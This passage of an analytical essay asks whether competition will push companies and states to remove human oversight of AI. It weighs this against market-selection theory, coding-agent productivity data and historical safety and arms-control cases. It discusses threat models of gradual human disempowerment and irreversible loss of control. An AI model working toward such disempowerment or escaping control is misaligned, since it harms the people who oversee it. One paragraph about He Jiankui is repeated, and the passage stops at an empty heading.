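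Laws could tax AI labour or require human approval, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to buy influence over legislators. They accept that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the process. The Factory Acts give this worry some support. The ten-hour campaign succeeded partly because manufacturers needed workers' political support, which AI companies rich enough to buy influence would need less. People's votes would still give them some influence, though, as long as elections mattered.

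The scenario depends on AI continuing to improve until it is better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment make the same assumption. If AI stopped short of that, the remaining human tasks would become more valuable, and the people who could do them would have considerable bargaining power.

### How strongly markets select

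Economists had argued about selection among companies for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that companies can't know which decision will bring the highest profit, because the future is uncertain. But the companies that happen to make profits survive, and others imitate them. An economist can therefore predict which practices will spread without assuming that managers are clever. Survivors need only do better than their competitors, so their practices may be far from the best possible.

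Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that businesses behave as if they were maximising profit, much as an expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. Businesses that don't will probably not last long. If he is right, a company director's personal reluctance to automate would hardly matter, because she would either automate eventually or lose her customers to a competitor.

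Sidney Winter examined this reasoning, beginning with his 1964 article *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. The objections he and others raised make Friedman's conclusion much less certain, though Winter didn't reject economic selection and later helped build a theory around it.

- Selection may be slow. Suppose companies that delegate to AI have 10 per cent of a market and grow 1 per cent a year faster than the others. They would need about 220 years to reach half of it. If they grew 10 per cent a year faster, they would need 23.
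- Companies with market power can survive without being efficient. A patent, loyal customers or a lack of competitors can protect a company that keeps more staff than it needs.
- Profitable companies have spare resources, and they may spend them on comfort, prestige or caution instead of expansion. A more efficient company that doesn't expand puts little pressure on the rest.
- Conditions change. A habit that pays this year may lose money next year, so companies with the best habits for today's market may not have time to displace the others.

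Frontier AI developers have few rivals, and a handful of them could fund some caution from profits or investors' money. Many companies that buy AI have less protection from competition, especially those with thin margins.

AI could also speed up selection. Winter's objection that selection is slow applies best when inefficient companies have to go bankrupt and efficient ones have to build new factories. A company can copy a competitor's use of software in weeks, and an AI agent that works for one customer can work for a thousand. But managers have to believe a practice is profitable before they imitate it, so the argument again depends on evidence about returns.

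### Whether autonomy pays now

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, provide some of the best evidence so far. They studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their work to records of AI use. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; interactive agents, which write code in a conversation with the developer; and autonomous agents, which carry out whole tasks. Commits, the individual changes that developers save, rose by 40, 140 and 180 per cent respectively. These effects are cumulative, so moving from interactive to autonomous agents raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times their original level, an increase of about 17 per cent.

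The gains shrank as the work got closer to the user. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50 per cent more projects but made only 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. As an illustration, suppose output depends equally on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1:

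output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Multiplying *A* by 2.8 raises output by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people would do only as much work as before, and that would limit output.

So a company that keeps human reviewers probably loses much less than the 180 per cent suggests, at least in software in early 2026. This weakens the payoff premise as a claim about the present. But Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to become a serious disadvantage once AI makes better and faster decisions than people. The study can't settle that, because it compared developers by the tools they used, rather than companies with and without human oversight, and didn't track which companies gained customers.

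The bottleneck could also increase the pressure to automate. When writing code was slow, a day of review was a small part of a project. Now that agents write code quickly, review takes up more of the schedule, and a manager who wants to release sooner will try to shorten review first. If AI became good enough to do the review, the elasticity would rise and so would the reward for removing people. If it didn't, companies that removed them anyway would release more faulty software, and buyers might notice.

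Companies may benefit from adopting agents even though total app use is flat. If people spend a fixed amount of time on apps, a developer who releases more of them can take users from one who releases fewer. Each company would then have a reason to adopt agents, even if the industry as a whole gained nothing.

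## When commercial competition made products less safe, and when it did not

A company that drops its human reviewers gains an advantage only if buyers don't notice the extra faults, or notice too late to matter. Makers of steamboats, cars and aircraft faced the same risk, so their history is a test of the payoff premise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent greater fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the competing 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that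 he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a re-engined 737, later called the MAX, with commitments from five airlines for 496 of them. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for developing a new aircraft.

This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of its evidence, though, consists of Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

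Competition clearly forced Boeing to change its plans. But re-engining an old aircraft is not in itself unsafe, and Airbus had just done it. The danger came from choices Boeing made afterwards.

One selling point of Boeing's 737 MAX was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without training in a simulator, which costs airlines time and money. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required simulator training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. Boeing made avoiding simulator training an objective of the plane's design.

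The MAX's larger engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing's engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

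People at Boeing had several warnings:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
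- In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a more powerful MCAS. Hours later the FAA granted Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

The employee who asked about the sensor was one of Boeing's "authorized representatives", staff who check, on the FAA's behalf, that a design meets the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

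On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Other countries grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

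The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified five causes: financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, faulty assumptions about MCAS and pilots, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among the authorized representatives, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. An unfinished internal FAA review had found no breach of the rules. The investigators concluded from this that the rules themselves were flawed.

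The grounding caused billions of dollars in losses (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In January 2020 Boeing expected the total to reach about $18.6 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. It lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, although the pandemic and problems with other aircraft also contributed.

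Boeing risked more than $18 billion to avoid a penalty of at most $400 million. A manager who put the chance of a grounding below 2 per cent would have expected this to save money, absurd as it looks in hindsight. For almost two years of commercial service, the gamble seemed to have worked. Boeing's share price even rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second.

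Competition explains why Boeing re-engined the 737 and why it was in a hurry, but a company less concerned with its margins could have made the same aircraft without the fatal design. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to the economist William Lazonick, so it could have afforded the Southwest penalty many times over. After the crashes it changed MCAS to use both sensors and recommended simulator training. The MAX returned to service in late 2020 and airlines kept ordering it, so a safer MAX could compete with the A320neo.

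### The Ford Pinto and its myth

The Pinto was a small car that Ford introduced in 1970 to compete with Volkswagen and Japanese imports. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the journalist Mark Dowie wrote that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because they weren't profitable according to its internal "cost-benefit analysis", which put a dollar value on human life. The law professor Richard Epstein recounted at the time that Ford's critics also said it had rushed to produce a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000.

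The analysis became notorious. It set the cost of a safety change, $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, against the harm that the change would prevent:

- cost: 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million
- benefit: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = about $49.5 million

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that Ford had prepared this document for the federal regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. Its figures covered American cars and light trucks in general, not the Pinto's tank, and the $200,000 came from the regulator. Schwartz also disputed Dowie's estimate of at least 500 deaths, since the regulator had counted 27 in rear-end Pinto fires. Overall, people died in Pintos at about the same rate as in other small cars of the time, but the Pinto was worse than average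 for fires after rear-end collisions, which were much rarer.

People have kept repeating the older story. One of them, a WardsAuto columnist, corrected himself almost 20 years after Schwartz's article, when a Ford manager wrote to complain.

Schwartz did accept that Ford had known of the tank's weakness and had turned down inexpensive improvements partly because of their cost. A California jury had judged the company more harshly in 1978, awarding $125 million in punitive damages over a 1972 crash that killed a driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. The state's appeal court upheld the judgment against Ford on 29 May 1981 (Leigey and Stelzmiller, 2022). An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980 over another fatal fire.

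Ford did pay for its cost-cutting, but nearly a decade after the crash, when it had already sold millions of Pintos. The $3.5 million was trivial for a company of its size. Bad publicity and the 1978 recall of about 1.5 million cars probably hurt it more.

### Why disasters mislead

Most accounts of disasters lack a comparison like the one Schwartz made with other small cars. Suppose that 100 companies each develop a new product, 90 of them on a tight schedule, and that three of the products turn out to be deadly. Even if schedules had no effect on safety, we would expect two or three of the deadly products to come from the hurried companies. An investigator who studied only the three disasters would probably find schedule pressure in most or all of them and might blame it. To learn whether hurry is dangerous, we need to compare how often hurried and unhurried products fail.

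The countdown clock that House investigators found in the 737 MAX programme's conference room is weak evidence that competition made the plane less safe, because plenty of companies with safe products must have kept something similar. The evidence about MCAS is stronger because it links the wish to avoid training costs to specific decisions about that system.

Looking only at successful industries would mislead in the opposite direction. Both kinds of study are also biased towards harms whose cause somebody found. Lead in petrol damaged people's health for decades without causing accidents that investigators could examine.

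### Airlines, profits and crashes

Airlines are a better test because investigators record their accidents, famous or not. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, particularly among the smaller carriers. In 2005, Raghavan and Rhoades used a longer run of data and again found the link mainly among smaller carriers.

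This supports part of the payoff premise. An airline short of money can save on maintenance or training now and may not suffer for it until later, if ever. But the pressure to do so depends on how close the airline is to financial trouble. A large, profitable airline had little reason to take the same risks, even if it had strong rivals. We also don't know that financial trouble caused the accidents, since bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance.

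Markets also punish airlines that crash, but only mildly. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders about 1 per cent of the company's value on average, and that passengers reacted little. A year later, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell only when it was to blame for the crash. Investors can make this distinction only because crash investigators publish their findings.

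Airline accident rates in the United States kept falling after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Competition became much fiercer, but the FAA continued to regulate safety. Boudry and Friederich use aviation as evidence that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous, provided that customers want safety, regulators require it and courts award damages. They add that the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and that the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

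Some argue that competition did not make nuclear power unsafe. Early critics predicted that rival suppliers would make reactors less safe as they rushed to build cheap plants. Instead, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, and some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive. However, many reactors belong to state companies or to utilities with a local monopoly, so their owners have faced less competition than airlines do.

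### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how competition and safety interact in a new industry that uses AI. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The operator in this car had been looking at her phone. Uber sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

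Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2023. On 2 October that year, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

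Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded more cautiously. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Research by its own staff has found that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. However, Waymo has had to recall software, including after its cars passed stopped school buses.

The cautious company won, but three companies are a small sample, and accidents weren't the only reason the other two failed. Uber's self-driving unit was losing a lot of money, and it had settled a trade secrets lawsuit with Waymo a month before the crash. General Motors said it quit because expanding was expensive and competition was growing. Waymo could also afford to be patient because Google's parent company was funding it.

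Tesla's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that the market reliably rewards caution. Critics have long accused the company of testing unfinished driver-assistance software on its customers. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash, but Tesla has remained one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Steamboat boilers before and after effective law

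American steamboats of the early nineteenth century carried high-pressure boilers, and captains competed on speed. Passengers liked a fast boat and couldn't judge the condition of its boiler. According to a government count of 1848, about 230 explosions had killed some 2,500 people since 1816.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The law required owners to have their hulls and boilers inspected regularly, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But it didn't specify how to test a boiler or what pressure was safe. Owners paid the inspectors a fee for each certificate, nobody licensed the engineers, and explosions continued.

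The law of 1852 was much more specific. Inspectors had to test boilers with water at well above their working pressure, and no boiler could operate above 110 pounds per square inch. Engineers and pilots on passenger boats needed licences. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system and could compare accidents in different districts and revise their methods. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke credits the law with a large fall in deaths.

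In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. Its captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because he would have lost the lucrative job of carrying the soldiers if he had waited for a proper repair.

Steamboats fit the payoff premise more closely than the MAX does. An owner who bought a stronger boiler and ran it gently had a slower, more expensive boat, and passengers could not tell that it was safer. The liability rule of 1838 was probably too weak to offset this disadvantage, since survivors had to find the owner and sue. The 1852 law imposed similar costs on competing passenger boats.

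### "Normal technology" and the reply

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. It describes races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, citing steamboats, garment factories, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. In each case, companies could make others bear the cost of poor safety, and buyers or workers couldn't easily judge the danger. The races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect races in AI to differ by sector and want sector regulators to deal with them through inspection, liability and certification. They exclude military AI, where states compete without a common regulator.

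Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. They think safety partly explains why some companies did better than others, and that the threat of losing a permit mattered even though regulation was fairly light. They describe social media as a failure, because companies compete for people's attention with recommendation algorithms and regulators have been slow to respond. They think the outcomes differed partly because a crash is easy to blame on a car, while researchers still argue about how much harm social media does, and because transport had a century to develop safety standards.

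Their critics can use that concession, because some harms from AI may be more like those of social media than those of car crashes. If a general-purpose model gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, or helps a criminal who would have found another way, nobody may be able to say how much harm its developer caused. Boudry and Friederich see two reasons why regulating AI could be harder than regulating reactors. Engineers know the ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can write rules for each, but a general AI system could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand the workings of a reactor much better than those of a large AI model.

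A harm might instead be obvious but too sudden or too large to correct afterwards. Steamboat law improved because people kept dying on steamboats. Regulators grounded the MAX after two crashes. If they had waited for the 15 further crashes the FAA had estimated, thousands more people would have died, but the industry could still have been fixed. If the first serious failure of an AI system were a pandemic or an irreversible loss of control, there might be no chance to improve the law.

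Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI spreads through the economy slowly, so smaller accidents should come first and give regulators time. Their answer is convincing for AI in driving, lending or medicine, where businesses need permission, insurance or customers' trust, but less convincing for a model that its developer uses internally for research, before any sector regulator has a reason to inspect it. Sector regulators would also have to overcome a mismatch between who is at risk and who is responsible. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them.

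### What separates the cases

Competing companies gain less from neglecting safety when buyers can see the danger. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but steamboat passengers couldn't see a weak boiler plate, and Pinto buyers couldn't see a vulnerable fuel tank. Airlines bought the 737 MAX for its fuel economy, and even their pilots didn't know that its MCAS flight-control software existed.

Even visible harm does little to make companies safer unless people can tell who is to blame. Investors punished airlines for crashes that were the airline's fault, and they could do so because official investigators determined who was at fault. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA first sent pilots advice that didn't mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it.

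Liability shifts some of the cost of an injury from the victim to the company. It worked slowly against Ford, and the 1838 steamboat law suggests it isn't enough when victims struggle to collect damages.

A regulator with power can act sooner than a court. California stopped Cruise's taxis within weeks of an accident in which nobody died. The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX after the first crash, but that power was of limited use because the agency relied on Boeing for information. It had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's employees and got its first complete picture of MCAS only after that crash had killed 189 people.

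People also need time to learn from mistakes. Fourteen years passed between the first steamboat law and the effective one, and nine between the California Pinto crash and the appeal court's ruling. Those delays cost lives, but steamboats and cars were not becoming much more powerful every few months. Frontier AI developers release new models at that pace, so a regulator who fully understands last year's accident may be writing rules for a system that few people still use.

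## When states and industries held back, and when they did not

The no-coordination premise looks strongest where the competitors are states. Congress could order every owner of a passenger steamboat to test his boilers, but nobody can give such an order to the United States, Russia and China at once. States have nevertheless tried to restrain one another many times, with very different results.

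### Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear of a German one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943. At about the same time the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept their own work small.

Competition with Germany explains why the United States started building an atomic bomb, but not why it finished. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's bomb project was not succeeding. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't rely on this while any doubt remained. That November, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced most of them the British were right. In a recollection quoted by the U.S. Army, their scientific leader, Samuel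 Goudsmit, pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory once the race with Germany turned out to be imaginary. The United States was still at war with Japan and still wanted the weapon.

For a time, many more countries seemed likely to build nuclear weapons. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without a test ban there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Today there are nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

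When Kennedy spoke, the test-ban talks had stalled over inspections. The Soviet Union had accepted them in principle, but the two sides disagreed over whether there should be three a year or seven. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the question by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. Kennedy told reporters that more than 90 governments had signed by 12 September. France and China refused, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

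Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had them promised to work towards disarmament. International inspectors check the civilian reactors and fuel plants of states that gave up the bomb. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and most of them ended without a weapon. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint. Many of the states that held back, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection, which gave them much of the benefit of a bomb without the expense.

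The nuclear powers have kept their weapons but sometimes limited the numbers. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year at the other's sites. The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. President Trump wants the next treaty to include China, but Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that Beijing is reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates China's arsenal at around 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

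### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The weapons were slow and hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly have helped its poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided no inspectors.

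The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, largely behind a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

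Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who later emigrated, said he had assumed the Americans were also violating the ban on biological weapons until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Because nobody could check compliance with the ban, each side could suspect the other of breaking it. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets without catching violators.

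The Soviet programme is the best evidence in these cases that states break agreements, but it is poor evidence for the displacement premise. The United States held back for two decades while its main rival secretly did not, and no one has identified anything the United States lost as a result.

### Battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that all three struggled to afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships and listing the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Less than three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most new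 construction for ten years and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons.

The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats can see. The rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty limited their size to 10,000 tons but not their number, so navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. Another treaty in 1930 closed part of that gap.

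Japanese naval officers resented being limited to three-fifths of the American tonnage, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after holding for 14 years. A year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

China's objection to a three-way nuclear treaty is similar. A limit that preserves the current ranking appeals most to the country that is ahead, and a country that is behind may sign only if it doubts it can catch up.

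### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980 because customers had no reason to pay more for them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

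In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Six months later DuPont announced it would stop making them. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010, and the rich countries paid for much of the conversion. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost customers. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

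DuPont had a commercial motive, because a company with a research department could sell the substitutes at a higher price. But those substitutes hardly existed commercially until governments created a market for them. This supports Drago's view that people can create substitutes deliberately.

The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal factories, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect the breach without access to any factory because they could measure the gas in the atmosphere.

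### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the remaining obstacles to cloning a human are probably not very great, but nobody has credibly reported doing it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, though doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. A third child was also born from the experiment. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million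 yuan. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, and Russian health officials called the idea premature.

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, breaking the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. No race followed, because the girls' possible resistance to one virus gave China no advantage that other countries had to match.

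### Does restraint fail when the advantage is overwhelming?

The table lists the conditions in each case to test Barnett and colleagues' claim that restraint fails when the advantage is quick and overwhelming. Nuclear weapons have two rows because the powers that built them first behaved very differently from the states that might have followed.

| Case | Advantage forgone | Number of actors | Checking compliance | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
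|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: first five powers | Overwhelming, within a few years | 5 | Hard at first; later satellites and inspections | None | None on building them; treaties limited American and Russian numbers until 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons: other states | Overwhelming against a neighbour without them, but years of work | About 30 with some interest | Fairly good: inspectors, satellites | An ally's protection, for some | Since 1968 for nearly all; India, Pakistan and North Korea tested later |
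| Biological weapons | Modest for a nuclear power | A handful with large programmes | Very hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
| Battleships | Large, over several years | 5 | Easy | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft carriers | 14 years |
| CFCs | Small savings, immediate | Dozens of producing countries | Easy: scientists measure the air | Developed largely because of the treaty | Since 1987, with one large known breach |
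| Cloned or edited children | Small, over decades | Many laboratories | Hard until somebody announces a birth | Embryo screening and other fertility treatment | Since 1997, with one known breach |

The first row fits the claim well. Nobody kept the bomb from the great powers, the first of which tested it in 1945 and the fifth in 1964. CFCs, cloning and embryo editing are compatible with the claim but don't test it, because it concerns only overwhelming advantages, which they didn't offer. Battleships are an ambiguous case. Admirals of the time thought them decisive, but a country could not gain a decisive lead quickly, and Barnett and colleagues allow that a technology can be delayed. Historians now tend to think that aircraft carriers were already making battleships obsolete, so a rating made with hindsight would put a smaller advantage in the table.

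Advantage alone doesn't explain how states acted on biological weapons. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for a modest and uncertain gain. A better explanation is that it expected to get away with cheating, as it did for almost 20 years.

The other potential nuclear states are the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues. They cite nuclear weapons as proof that humanity can't resist a decisive technology, and write that many countries developed them. But about 180 countries haven't, including dozens that could. Barnett and colleagues could answer that an ally's protection can replace a country's own weapons. That is true of Japan, but less convincing for Sweden, which abandoned a serious programme in the 1960s without a formal alliance, or for Ukraine, which sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for security assurances. Ukraine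 never had full control of those warheads, but many Ukrainians have regretted the decision since Russia invaded.

Another possible answer is that the claim is only about humanity as a whole, and holds as soon as anyone builds the technology. But then it tells us little about whether each competitor has to follow, which the race premise requires. If AI followed the nuclear pattern, a few states would have the most dangerous systems and most would go without, under inspection. Many people would find that alarming, but competition would not have forced every state to build such systems.

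Their remaining examples are Catholic monarchies that tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case, one government or a group of like-minded ones tried to keep something from people who wanted it, without an agreement among the main competitors. These examples are therefore evidence about bans imposed on others, and not much about coordination. Encryption is still a useful warning for AI, because anyone who has a trained model can copy it, as with encryption software.

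Evidence could refute the claim about single states, and Kennedy's forecast is a rough test. He expected far more nuclear powers than there are, but only if the negotiations failed, so he may have been right about both the danger and the remedy. It is hard to imagine refuting the claim about humanity as a whole. That would take a technology that everyone thought feasible and decisive but nobody built for decades, and governments often can't be sure that a weapon is feasible until someone has built it. If the Americans had reached the same conclusion as the Germans in 1942, historians might now regard the atomic bomb as an idea that never looked practical.

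The table suggests a rival explanation, that restraint lasts when others can see a breach. This accounts for the Soviet germ programme, the CFC factories and the 14 years of the naval treaty. Cloning counts against it, since restraint has lasted there even though a secret laboratory would be hard to find. Six cases are too few to settle the matter. The ease of checking also wasn't fixed in advance, because the test-ban negotiators chose to ban only what they could detect.

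The no-coordination premise also includes the words "in time". The Washington conference took three months, because the ships were easy to count and all the governments wanted to save money. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. Unlike the Washington conference, both took a long time compared with the gap between generations of AI models.

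### Technologies that nobody pursued

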